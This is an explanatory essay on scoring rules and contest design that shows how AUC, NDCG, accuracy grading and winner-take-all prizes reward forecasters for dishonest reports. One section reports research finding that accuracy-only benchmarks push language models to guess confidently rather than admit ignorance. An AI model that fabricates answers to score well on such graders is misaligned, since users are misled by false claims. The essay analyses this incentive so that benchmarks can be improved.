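AUC is also strictly proper if the forecaster thinks the events are independent. When exactly one of two events happens, the number of pairs depends only on how many of the other events happen, and under independence that number is unrelated to which of the two happened. Four is the smallest number of events for which the problem can arise, because three events produce two pairs whether one or two of them are positive.

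Byrne calls that example "rather contrived" and offers a second one. A forecaster ranks 100 events, 10 of which share some feature, and gives equal weight to two theories. Events with the feature have a 40% chance under the first theory and 95% under the second, while the rest have 50% and 90%. The averages are 67.5% for the 10 special events and 70% for the rest, so an honest list puts the special events at the bottom. Its expected AUC is 0.496, against 0.504 for a list that puts them at the top. If the first theory is true, about half the events happen, so there are about 2,500 pairs of one event that happened and one that didn't. If the second is true, about 90 happen and 10 don't, so there are about 900 pairs and each counts nearly three times as much. The forecaster therefore gets a higher expected AUC by ranking the events as if the second theory were certain.

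The reward for dishonesty here is only 0.008, even though the two theories differ greatly. Byrne suspects that some mild, realistic condition would make AUC proper, which seems plausible for large contests with varied questions. Independence is not realistic for a forecaster, since it would mean that learning 99 of the outcomes would not change your forecast for the last one. Questions about whether AI systems will pass various tests by the end of the year, for example, would be far from independent, because fast progress in the field would turn many of the answers to yes.

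AUC fails completely when forecasters add events to a single ranked list one at a time and learn each outcome before adding the next. They can place each new event between the known positives and the known negatives. Every pair is then in the right order whatever the outcome, so a forecaster who knows nothing gets a perfect score. The raw count of correctly ordered pairs has the same weakness.

### NDCG

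Search engine users look mostly at the top of the list, so researchers give the first places more weight when they score search results. Discounted cumulative gain, or DCG, adds up the values of the relevant pages, each reduced according to its place. With the usual logarithmic discount, a relevant page is worth 1 point in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third. A query with many relevant pages can have a far higher DCG than a query with one, so researchers usually divide by the highest DCG that any order could produce. The result is normalized DCG, or NDCG, which is 1 for a perfect list.

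Suppose there is a 50% chance that only pages A and B are relevant, a 45% chance that only page C is, and a 5% chance that none is. C is the least likely to be relevant, but the list with the highest expected NDCG puts it first.

| Order | NDCG if A and B are relevant | NDCG if C is relevant | Expected NDCG | Expected DCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 | **1.04** |
| A-C-B | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 1.03 |
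| C-A-B | 0.69 | 1.00 | **0.80** | 1.02 |

The best possible DCG is 1.63 when A and B are relevant and 1 when C is. Dividing each page's chance of being relevant by the matching value gives 0.31 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.45 for C. NDCG rewards sorting the pages by these numbers, which puts C first. The case with no relevant page has no effect, because every order then gets the same score. AUC would reward the honest order here, because there are two pairs of a relevant and an irrelevant page whether one or two of the three pages are relevant.

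*Learning Scoring Functions with Order-Preserving Losses and Standardized Supervision* (Buffoni, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2011) states the general result. DCG rewards sorting pages by their expected value, while NDCG rewards sorting them by the expected ratio of a page's value to the best DCG for that outcome. Duchi and colleagues derive the same condition. These papers are about learning to rank, the branch of machine learning that trains models to order items, and they cover how to train a model with NDCG as the goal. If the goal is instead to put pages in order of relevance, the same result proves that NDCG is improper.

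Training a model to predict relevance accurately is therefore not the way to get the best NDCG. Ravikumar, Tewari and Yang (2011), in *On NDCG Consistency of Listwise Ranking Methods*, found that several common training losses do not lead to the best NDCG, showed how to correct them, and got better NDCG on real data with corrected losses. *Online Learning to Rank with Top-k Feedback* (2016) gives one corrected version, which trains the model to predict each page's value divided by the best possible DCG, using squared error as the loss. In the example above, a model trained this way would learn to put C first.

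The division can also change which of two systems wins. Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023), in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, imagine two recommendation systems that each show one item to two users. The first system's item is worth 1 to both users. The second system's item is worth nothing to one user and 2.5 to the other. The second system has the higher average DCG, at 1.25 against 1.00. If we divide each value by the most that one item could have earned from that user, the first system wins by 0.70 to 0.50. (The paper uses a larger divisor for the second user and gets 0.64 to 0.36.)

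Jeunen and colleagues suggest that anyone who needs a normalized figure sum DCG over all users and then divide once. Both systems then have the same divisor, so the one with the higher DCG always gets the higher score. This doesn't make the score proper for a forecaster, because the divisor still depends on outcomes the forecaster hasn't seen. With many independent queries, however, the incentive to misreport should almost vanish, as it does for skill scores based on the Brier score.

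Some search scores reward dishonest lists for a different reason. Suppose there is a 51% chance that only pages W and X are relevant and a 49% chance that only Y and Z are. Two pages are relevant either way, so no divisor can vary, and W-X-Y-Z is an honest list. But expected reciprocal rank, which models a user who reads down the list until a page satisfies them, gives W-Y-X-Z a higher average score, 0.45 compared with 0.43, because that list covers both possibilities early. Buffoni and colleagues use the even-odds version of this belief to prove that neither expected reciprocal rank nor average precision, another common measure, reduces to sorting pages by an average value for each page. Duchi and colleagues show that this problem disappears for expected reciprocal rank if the pages' relevance is independent.

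### Accuracy and guessing

Leaderboards for language models often rank them by accuracy, the share of questions they answer correctly. The problem with this measure is that a wrong answer scores no lower than an admission of ignorance. The divisor doesn't cause a problem, because the number of questions is the same whatever the models answer.

Accuracy grading gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has 10% confidence in an answer, giving it earns 0.1 points in expectation, while abstaining earns 0. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, however uncertain the model is. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong. The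 tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but they think an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with fabricated details.

Accuracy is a proper score for the most likely answer, but it is improper when the instruction is "answer only if you know", which is how many users would like a model to behave. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

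| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | **24%** | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | **−4** |

On an accuracy leaderboard, o4-mini ranks first even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the model ranked below it. A penalty of just 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

### Penalties for wrong answers

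To make a model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t, a benchmark can give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model that answers with confidence p then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. Exams for people have long used such penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

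Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold in each question, and say that it could be random. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns t, which creates the same incentive as the penalty. Suppose also that t is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that a model states its confidence q and answers whenever q is above t. If its answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is pq + (1 − q²)/2, which is highest when q = p. Apart from a term that q doesn't affect, this score is half the Brier penalty with its sign reversed. Random thresholds therefore reward a model for giving an accurate confidence, while the score at a single threshold depends only on whether that confidence is above or below one value.

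In a *Nature* follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the same group (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple way to reduce false answers on four models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. Over 4,326 questions, this reduced every model's wrong answers but also its accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high place on an accuracy leaderboard would have to reject the method.

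The paper also reports that GPT-5-mini was slightly less accurate than o4-mini because it often abstained, but became more accurate than o4-mini when the questions stated how they would be scored. So at least part of its deficit came from abstaining on questions it could have answered correctly.

Artificial Analysis runs a factual test called AA-Omniscience and publishes both kinds of ranking. Its main index "rewards correct answers, penalizes hallucinations, and has no penalty for refusing to answer", and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. In autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first for accuracy, at 68%, but third on the index, behind Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. In the table, "about" marks figures calculated from the others, taking the index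 as the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max effort) | **68%** | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max effort) | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | **54** |

Gemini 4 Carbon would come first under any penalty above roughly half a point. The index uses a full point, which sets the threshold for answering at 50% confidence. Kalai and colleagues consider this better than no penalty but not right for every use, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about how many people a lift can carry. Choosing a fixed penalty means judging how harmful errors are, and the choice can change the order of the models.

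It is harder to say how much of the guessing comes from leaderboards. Kalai and colleagues argue that models would make things up after their first stage of training even without any benchmark. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. Later training could teach it to abstain, but they argue that accuracy leaderboards discourage developers from doing this. That pressure alone doesn't determine how often a model guesses, because current models differ widely. In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

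## Models of contests that pay the top ranks

A rank prize is a reward that depends on a forecaster's position among the other forecasters, and winner-take-all is the extreme case. Anyone competing for a rank prize, such as a developer who wants a model to take first place on a leaderboard, cares about a score only as far as it beats the others. Even under a strictly proper score, the report most likely to win a rank prize can be very different from the honest one.

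### One event and two forecasters

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two forecasters predict a single event and the one with the better Brier score wins. The first believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event does not happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they instead report anything above 90%, they win whenever the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance. Reporting 95% raises their expected Brier penalty only from 0.16 to 0.1825, but it quadruples their chance of winning.

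The rival can reason the same way, and will report 96% if they expect a report of 95%. The reports stop rising only when both reach 100% and each forecaster has an even chance of winning the tie. Neither then gains by lowering their report, because a lower report wins only if the event doesn't happen. Anyone reading the results sees two forecasts of 100%, even though neither forecaster is certain.

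This is exaggeration, often called extremizing in the literature, which means reporting a probability closer to 0 or 1 than one believes. It can help even a forecaster who knows nothing. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a contest between an expert and a novice. Suppose the expert knows that one of two outcomes has an 80% chance, while the novice has no idea which is more likely. If both are honest, the novice reports 50% and the expert wins 80% of the time. But if the novice reports 0% or 100% at random, a lucky guess beats the expert's 80%, and the novice's chance of winning rises from 20% to 50%. The expert's best response is to claim certainty too. At that equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the expert wins 65% of the time.

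Few forecasters care only about winning. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, studied a competitive forecaster who wants both a good proper score and a bonus for beating a rival. They examined the best reply to an honest rival and the equilibrium when the rival is also competitive, and found that a competitive forecaster should typically exaggerate.

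We can see why in a simplified version. Suppose the rival's report is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, whether or not the event happens. A forecaster who reports q then gets the better Brier score with probability q if the event happens and 1 − q if it doesn't. Someone who believes the event is 80% likely therefore wins with probability 0.2 + 0.6q, which is highest when they report 100%. This is also their expected payment under the improper rule that pays forecasters the probability they gave to what happened, so the contest gives them the same incentive as that rule.

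If the forecaster gives weight w to winning and 1 − w to the score itself, the best report is 0.8 + 0.3w/(1 − w), up to a limit of 100%. The best report is therefore 90% when a quarter of the weight is on winning, and 100% when 40% or more is.

Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that exaggeration can make a well-calibrated forecaster look overconfident. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster thinks are 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, so a forecaster who reports 90% for them will look overconfident. A decision maker who knows how the forecaster exaggerates can correct for it. In the simplified version with a quarter of the weight on winning, a report of 90% always means a belief of 80%. But everyone whose belief is 87.5% or higher reports 100%, so the decision maker can't tell those beliefs apart. The decision maker also has to know how much each forecaster cares about winning, which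 forecasters have little reason to disclose.

### Choosing a winner without a lottery

A prize rule is incentive compatible if honest reporting maximizes a forecaster's chance of winning, and strictly so if every other report gives a lower chance. A rule is deterministic if the reports and outcomes alone determine who wins. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule is strictly incentive compatible.

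The proof works by counting. In a contest with one event, if the other entrants' reports are held fixed, any report you submit has one of four results: you always win, you never win, you win only if the event happens, or you win only if it doesn't. Among five possible reports, such as 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, at least two must therefore win in exactly the same cases. If you believe one of those two, reporting the other gives you the same chance of winning, so honesty is not strictly best.

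The same argument holds with more events. With two events there are four possible outcomes and 16 sets of outcomes in which a report could win, and with three events there are 256 sets. The number of sets grows extremely fast but is always finite, while a forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities to report.

The theorem shows that an organiser who wants honesty to be strictly the best strategy in a contest for a single prize has to leave part of the decision to chance. It still allows non-random rules under which honesty is only tied for best. For example, if the organiser always gives the prize to the first entrant in the alphabet, nobody gains by lying or by being honest. The example with 80% and 90% is a more serious objection than the theorem to paying the top scorer, since honesty there has a much lower chance of winning.

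### Prizes shared among the correct

Besides exaggerating, an entrant can get ahead of rivals by choosing an answer that few of them have chosen. Suppose ten entrants all think that lab A has a 70% chance of leading a leaderboard and lab B has a 30% chance. Each is asked which lab will lead, and the organiser draws the winner at random from those who were right. The honest answer is A, but if the other nine name A, the tenth has a 7% chance of winning by naming A too and a 30% chance by naming B.

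| Entrants naming A | Entrants naming B | Chance of winning for each who names A | Chance of winning for each who names B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 7% | – |
| 9 | 1 | 7.8% | 30% |
| 8 | 2 | 8.8% | 15% |
| **7** | **3** | **10%** | **10%** |
| 6 | 4 | 11.7% | 7.5% |

When seven entrants name A and three name B, nobody gains by switching. An entrant who moves from A to B lowers their chance from 10% to 7.5%, and one who moves from B to A lowers it to 8.8%. Three of the ten have named a lab they expect to lose, but the seven-to-three split matches the probabilities they all believe. Ten honest answers of "A" would not have revealed those probabilities.

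That only works if the organiser knows the entrants share a belief. Otherwise a 7–3 split could equally come from seven people who honestly favour A and three who honestly favour B. The entrants also need a way to decide who will name B. If they can't coordinate and each chooses at random, in equilibrium each names A with a probability of about 71%, and the split varies from one contest to the next.

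Laster, Bennett and Geoum found the same pattern in a model of professional economists (*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, 1999). The economists share all their information, so they know the true probability distribution of the figure they are forecasting. Some clients monitor accuracy closely, while occasional clients go to whoever did best in the last period. In equilibrium, the economists publish a range of forecasts that resembles the true distribution, even though they all expect the same figure.

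In a very large winner-take-all contest, a forecaster's payoff is the probability of being exactly right divided by the share of rivals who would be right with the same forecast. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, use this formula to show why forecasters exaggerate their private evidence. Suppose the public consensus for inflation is 2%, a forecaster's private evidence points to 4%, and both are equally reliable. The honest forecast is 3%. Many rivals also lean towards the consensus, so a forecaster who wins with a forecast near it shares the prize with more of them. If every forecaster's private evidence is this reliable, then in equilibrium they put about 62% of the weight on that evidence instead of 50%, and this forecaster publishes about 3.2%.

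Concern for reputation has the opposite effect. If clients assume that forecasts are honest, they will infer from a forecast of 3% that the forecaster's private evidence pointed to 4%. But the forecaster expects inflation to be 3%, so that evidence will probably look inaccurate. A forecast of 2.5% would lead clients to infer evidence of 3%, which is the forecaster's own best guess. Marinovic and colleagues combine the two motives and find that forecasters are too cautious or too bold, depending on which motive is stronger, and that honesty is best only when the two exactly cancel.

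Some seismologists have compared earthquake forecasts with the parimutuel gambling score, which also divides by the probabilities that competing forecasts gave to the outcome. The evaluator stakes one unit for each forecast, split between "earthquake" and "no earthquake" in proportion to its probabilities, then divides the pot among the forecasts in proportion to their stakes on what happened. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, prove that this score is in general improper.

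To see the fault, suppose the true chance of an earthquake is 2% and three forecasts give 1%, 2% and a higher figure.

| Forecasts | Expected profit of the 1% forecast | Expected profit of the correct 2% forecast | Expected profit of the highest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2% and 6% | **+0.69%** | +0.34% | −1.03% |
| 1%, 2% and 2.5% | −0.08% | +0.02% | **+0.06%** |

In both rows, the correct forecast has a lower expected profit than a wrong one. In the first row the average forecast is 3%, which is too high, so stakes on "no earthquake" make a profit on average, and the forecast with the most staked on that side profits most. In the second row the average is about 1.8%, which is too low, so the highest forecast profits most. A correct forecast that lies between two others can therefore at best tie for the highest expected profit. Serafini and colleagues likewise conclude that the direction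 of the bias depends on which forecasts take part.

With only two forecasts, a correct one always has the higher expected profit, because their average lies between the truth and the mistaken forecast. But a forecaster can still gain by misreporting. Someone who believes 80% and knows that the only rival will report 50% has a slightly higher expected profit from reporting 83%. Serafini and colleagues advise against using the score to compare several forecasts and recommend care with two. Subtracting the other forecasters' average score, as Metaculus does for its Peer score, avoids this problem.

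### Averages of strategic forecasts

In 1906, the British scientist Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a fair. Their average was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight. The best guessers won prizes, a detail people tend to leave out when they tell this story, as they often do, to show the value of averaging many independent opinions. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer (2013), in *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, argue that such prizes can make an average more accurate, even though they make individual forecasts dishonest.

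In their model, forecasters predict a quantity such as next month's sales, and the closest forecast wins the whole prize. Each forecaster has some information that everyone shares and some that is private. The model assumes that errors in this information follow normal distributions, that everyone knows how reliable each source is, and that each forecaster cares only about the prize. The results apply as the number of forecasters grows without limit and the prize grows in proportion to it.

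Suppose the shared information is equivalent to one past observation of the quantity, and each forecaster also has one private observation. An honest forecaster averages the two. In the contest's equilibrium, forecasters ignore the shared observation and report the private one. The table shows the mean squared errors that follow from the formulas in Lichtendahl and colleagues' slides for a 2011 talk, in units of the variance of a single observation.

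| | Honest forecasts | Contest forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the shared observation | 50% | 0% |
| Error of one forecaster | **1.5** | 2.0 |
| Error of a very large crowd's average | 1.25 | **1.0** |

Averaging cancels the errors in the private observations because they differ between forecasters. It can't cancel the error in the shared observation, which is in every honest forecast. When the contestants drop the shared observation, their average forecast becomes 20% more accurate, but each individual forecast becomes 33% less accurate. The error left in the average comes from the randomness of the outcome itself.

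If forecasters each have several private observations, their private estimates lie closer together, so it is harder to stand out. In equilibrium they add random noise to their estimates, which has the same effect as reporting only their latest private observation. Each forecast is then of little use on its own. According to the slides, firms that run such a contest should not later punish people for poor individual forecasts.

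Witkowski and colleagues reply that a simple average is the wrong standard. In the example above, an organiser who knows the shared observation could double the honest average and subtract that observation. This leaves the average of the private observations, so the error is again 1.0, and each forecast is still honest. Forecasts of yes/no events allow similar corrections. The extremized mean, for example, averages the reported probabilities and then moves the result further from 50%. Witkowski and colleagues say such methods consistently beat simple averaging in practice and can take advantage of honest reports.

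This seems a good answer for an organiser who is free to choose how to combine forecasts. The mathematical result still favours a contest if the organiser will only take a simple average and nobody will use the individual forecasts. But the model leaves out the time that entrants in a contest spend predicting each other when they could be working on the question.

### Contests with many questions

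Many people believe that these problems fade when a contest has enough questions. Monroe and colleagues call this belief "folklore" and cite the statistician David Aldous, who wrote that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest'". The citation is a little unfair, because that sentence in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) is about the expected score, and Aldous later writes that someone who only wants to win should not report truthfully.

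The problem can remain however many questions a contest has. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, all entrants report 50% on every question except the last. On that question, one entrant believes the probability is 80%, and the others report slightly more, up to 90%. Everyone ties on the earlier questions, so the last one decides the contest. The entrant raises their chance of winning from 20% to 80% by reporting 100% instead of 80%. But they misreport on only one question, so the average misreport shrinks toward zero as the contest grows.

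Monroe and colleagues looked for misreporting that does not shrink in this way. In their model, each event is like the toss of a biased coin. One expert knows each coin's bias, while the other entrants know nothing and believe the chance of heads is always 50%. The entrant with the best total Brier score wins. The expert does better by moving forecasts towards 50%, which Monroe and colleagues call hedging, than by exaggerating.

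Suppose the likelier side of each coin has an 80% chance and the other entrants honestly report 50%. An expert who reports 80% wins if more than 65% of the tosses go the likelier way. Reporting 65%, halfway between the truth and the others' reports, lowers that threshold to 57.5%. Over 30 tosses, this raises the expert's chance of winning from 97.4% to 99.7%. The expert's expected score gets worse, but it also varies less, which helps someone who is far ahead to win. MacKay made the same trade-off in the York football contest.

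The paper's theorem applies to any contest with enough events, provided the expert knows sufficiently more than the other entrants. If every entrant reports something close to their belief, the expert wins in strictly more cases by moving halfway to 50%. Near-honest reporting by everyone therefore can't be an equilibrium, however many events the organiser adds.

But the reward for hedging shrinks as the contest gets longer. With 100 tosses, the honest expert in the example wins more than 99.9% of the time, so hedging can add almost nothing. An expert who also cared slightly about the score itself, as in Lichtendahl and Winkler's model, would do better to stay honest in a long enough contest. The theorem refutes the claim that many questions make honesty optimal for someone who cares only about winning, but it does not show that experts in long contests have a strong incentive to hedge.

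Nobody has worked out the equilibrium of a large contest of this kind. Even with only two tosses and one rival, the expert never reports the true probability in equilibrium if the likelier side has a chance between 50% and 67%. Instead, the expert chooses at random between reporting 50% on both tosses and claiming certainty on one toss while reporting 50% on the other.

Monroe and colleagues also found that the folklore is nearly right for two forecasters who are uncertain about the outcomes and each other's reports, and who each have roughly a 20% to 80% chance of winning. When there are many questions, the score on any one of them can change a forecaster's chance of winning only slightly, and over that small range the chance rises almost linearly with the score. An increasing linear function of a proper score is also proper, so each forecaster's best report on every question is close to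 their belief. Halving the guaranteed limit on misreporting takes about 16 times as many questions.

Adding questions also undermines the condition that both forecasters can win, because even a slightly better forecaster will eventually build a secure lead in a long contest. The contest therefore needs enough questions that no single answer matters much, but few enough that the leader still has a serious rival. Monroe and colleagues suggest that organisers could also reveal less on the leaderboard during the contest, so that entrants don't know when they are far ahead or behind.

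The result covers only two forecasters. With more, each has to beat the best of the others, whose score will usually be higher than any one rival's expected score. Even a good forecaster can then expect to score less than they will probably need to win, which gives them a reason to gamble. Monroe and colleagues expect skilled forecasters in a large field to exaggerate for this reason, but have not proved it.

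### Lucky winners in an honest contest

Aldous ran simulations to find where the winner of a large contest ranks in accuracy when every contestant is honest. The simulated contests had 300 contestants and 100 questions, with true probabilities ranging from 5% to 95%. The most accurate contestant always stated the true probability, the least accurate was 30 percentage points too high or too low at random on each question, and the others were spread evenly between them.

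When only two of these contestants compete, the more accurate one usually wins. A contestant whose typical error is five percentage points smaller has about a 75% chance of getting the better score, and one whose error is ten points smaller has about a 90% chance. In the full contest, however, the most frequent winners ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate forecasters never won.

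The best forecasters give nearly the same probabilities and get nearly the same score, so together they have little more chance of winning than one of them would alone. Less accurate forecasters make many different errors. They score worse on average, but in a large field some of them will happen to err toward the actual outcome on most questions. Aldous gives the example of 100 events, each with a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster gets a total penalty of exactly 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random for each event gets 26 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1, and so has around a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster.

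The result depends on having some nearly perfect forecasters. When Aldous made everyone less accurate, with typical errors from 15 to 45 percentage points, better forecasters won more often than worse ones, although wins were still less concentrated among the best forecasters than one might expect. Aldous also warns that the model treats contestants' errors as independent. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so one of them is less likely to be uniquely lucky.

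More questions should help an organiser to find the best forecaster. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that, with enough questions, there is an equilibrium in which the best forecaster has the highest total score with high probability, even if entrants misreport. The number of questions they propose grows slowly with the number of entrants but quickly as the gap in accuracy narrows, and halving the gap quadruples the number needed. By that standard, 100 questions may be far too few to tell apart the best entrants in a strong field.

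Luck of this kind also gives accurate forecasters a reason to be dishonest. Suppose the perfect forecaster in the contest with 50% events faces 100 rivals who each report 40% or 60% at random on each event. A perfect forecaster who reports 50% every time has less than a one in a million chance of finishing first, even counting ties. Deliberately choosing between 40% and 60% at random would raise that chance to about 1 in 101, the same as each rival's.

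## What forecasters did in real contests

The website Kaggle runs a yearly contest on US college basketball that closely resembles these models. Entrants submit probabilities, a proper score ranks the entries, and only the top few win money. Glickman and Sonas (2015), in *Introduction to the NCAA men's basketball prediction methods issue*, describe the 2014 contest, which they helped to run. Before the men's national knockout tournament began, entrants gave a probability for each of the 2,278 possible pairings of its 68 teams. Their score was the average log penalty over 63 games, and the best score won $15,000. The 243 entrants could each submit up to two sets of forecasts, and they submitted 428 in total.

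The winning pair later simulated the tournament 10,000 times using everyone's real entries. When they assumed that one of their own two entries contained the exact probabilities, it came first in only 12% to 16% of the simulations, though that is at least 50 times as often as an entry picked at random would. Accuracy helped much more here than in Aldous's simulations, where the most accurate forecasters never won. The difference is probably because a perfect forecaster in the Kaggle field had fewer near-identical rivals.

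### Entries designed to win a prize

The best-documented case of a contestant planning for the prize is Andrew Landgraf, a statistician who won a forecasting contest in 2017 (Ohio State University, *Andrew Landgraf (Statistics PhD '15) Wins 1st Place Prize*, 2017). Landgraf built one model of the games and used entries from 2015 to build another of what rivals would submit. Landgraf then simulated the tournament and its leaderboard 10,000 times and looked for the pair of entries that most often reached the top five, the places with prizes.

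The candidates came from the range of probabilities that were plausible under the model of the games. The average of that range was Landgraf's honest forecast. Landgraf estimated that submitting it would give a 15% chance of a top-five finish, while submitting the best pair of candidates would give 25%. This compares one entry with two, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the optimization. But a second copy of the honest forecast would add almost nothing to the chance of a prize, so a second entry helps only if it differs from what the contestant believes.

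Both percentages depend on the model of the rivals. That model matched the 2016 leaderboard well and predicted the fifth-place score in 2017, although more entries than expected did well that year. One win cannot show whether 25% was right. Landgraf beat more than 440 competitors, according to *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, an article from Landgraf's employer, Battelle. The next year, when only the top three won prizes, Landgraf put the chance of winning one at about 4%.

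### Bets on single games

A simpler way to stand out is to report 0% or 100% for a few games. Firke (2019) writes in *Double check your work (Kaggle Women's NCAA tournament 2019)* that contestants need such bets to win. Firke submitted one entry without them to that year's women's contest and meant the other to be a copy with three bets, on Michigan, Michigan State and Buffalo to win their first games. Firke estimated only about a 10% chance that all three would win, but thought that this result might be enough for a prize.

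Michigan and Buffalo won, but a coding error had left out the bets on them, so the two entries were identical. After nine games, Firke was 294th out of 505, with an average log penalty of 0.359. With the bets, the penalty would have been 0.195 and Firke would have been 15th. The difference implies that the plain entry gave about a 23% chance that both teams would win. If that was right, a contestant who made just these two bets would have ruined their entry more than three times out of four, because a wrong forecast of 100% has a nearly infinite log penalty.

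Other contestants also discussed betting openly. In slides about the 2015 contest, Arfa (2015) advises entrants to "gamble more" by adjusting their forecasts for a few games by hand, and says that most of the top and bottom teams did so, but gives no count. *The Competition*, a set of class notes on the 2023 contest, includes code for forecasting that South Florida is certain to beat Marquette, or that Kansas is certain to win every game, as an option for students who would "like to gamble".

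Whether such strategies win money depends on what the other contestants do. In *To Gamble or Not to Gamble in Kaggle's March Madness Competition*, the blogger adamwlev simulated 900 contestants who all knew the true odds and exaggerated by different amounts, from not at all to almost completely. Over 700 tournaments, the honest contestant won $5,057 on average, while the one with the sixth-smallest exaggeration won $31.

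This result follows from the contest's design, so it is weaker support for honesty than it looks. In about half of all tournaments, favourites do worse than their odds imply, and the entries then finish in order from least to most exaggerated. The honest contestant was the most cautious of the 900 and had no honest rivals, so it won the $10,000 first prize about half the time. A large group of honest contestants would have shared that money.

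In another of adamwlev's tests, contestants added random errors of different sizes to the true odds. None of the 88 most accurate contestants won anything, which agrees with Aldous's result. When the contestants also differed in skill, exaggeration seemed to help in some of the less accurate groups, but adamwlev thought more simulations were needed to be sure.

### Changes to Kaggle's scoring

Kaggle used the log penalty in the early contests, and Google's *One Shining AI Moment* describes the same rule for a later contest with $100,000 in prizes. By 2023 Kaggle had switched to the Brier score. Both rules are strictly proper, but the switch made bets on single games much safer.

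| Forecast for a game with a 50% chance | Log penalty | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report of 50% | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Report of 100%, team wins | 0 | 0 |
| Report of 100%, team loses | nearly infinite | 1 |

One wrong bet ends a contestant's chance of winning under the log penalty, but it adds only 0.75 to a Brier score totaled over dozens of games, so the contestant can still recover. The Brier score therefore does nothing to solve the problem of the rank prize, and may make it worse.

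In 2024, Kaggle replaced probabilities with brackets, each naming a winner for every game. Entrants submitted between one and 100,000 brackets, and Kaggle averaged the brackets' scores. Someone who thinks a team has a 70% chance of winning could name it in 70% of their brackets. But if each correct pick earns fixed points, each bracket they switch to the favourite raises their expected score by the same amount, so they do best by naming it in all of them. A rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened has the same fault.

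Probabilities and the Brier score were back by 2026. *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st* (LaRock, 2026) describes an entry that came 21st out of 3,485 in a contest covering both the men's and women's tournaments. LaRock had been tempted to lower some favourites' chances by hand to allow for upsets, but worked out that any such change makes the Brier score worse on average, which is correct if the model's probabilities are right. For example, lowering a true 93% to 88% raises the expected penalty by 0.05², or 0.0025. This argument is only about the expected score, so it does not show that honesty gives the best chance of finishing first. LaRock's result does show that someone can come very high in a large field without making such changes.

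### Standing out in M6

The M6 contest, which ended in February 2023, had separate forecasting and investment parts that used the same 100 assets. Half were shares in large US companies and half were exchange-traded funds. In the forecasting part, teams gave the probability that each asset's return would rank in each fifth of the 100 returns. The organisers scored these forecasts with the ranked probability score, a proper penalty that is smaller for near misses.

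The evidence of strategic behaviour comes from the contest's investment part, where teams submitted portfolios instead of probabilities. A team could take a long position in an asset, which gains when the price rises, or a short position, which gains when it falls. The score was the portfolio's return divided by a measure of its risk. The top five teams over the year and the top three in each quarter won prizes.

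Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, calculated how a team with no special knowledge of the market could best aim for first place. About three quarters of all positions in the contest were long, so a team could separate itself from the others by going short. The best strategy was to start with mostly short positions, switch to long ones after getting ahead so that the team's results moved with those of its rivals, and take more short ones after falling far behind. Staněk tested this in a simulation with 163 teams, the number that completed the contest.

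| Portfolio | Average score | Chance of first place | Chance of a top-20 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical team | 2.96 | 0.6% | 12.3% |
| Equal long positions in everything | **6.37** | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Strategy aimed at first place | −6.78 | **1.9%** | **12.6%** |

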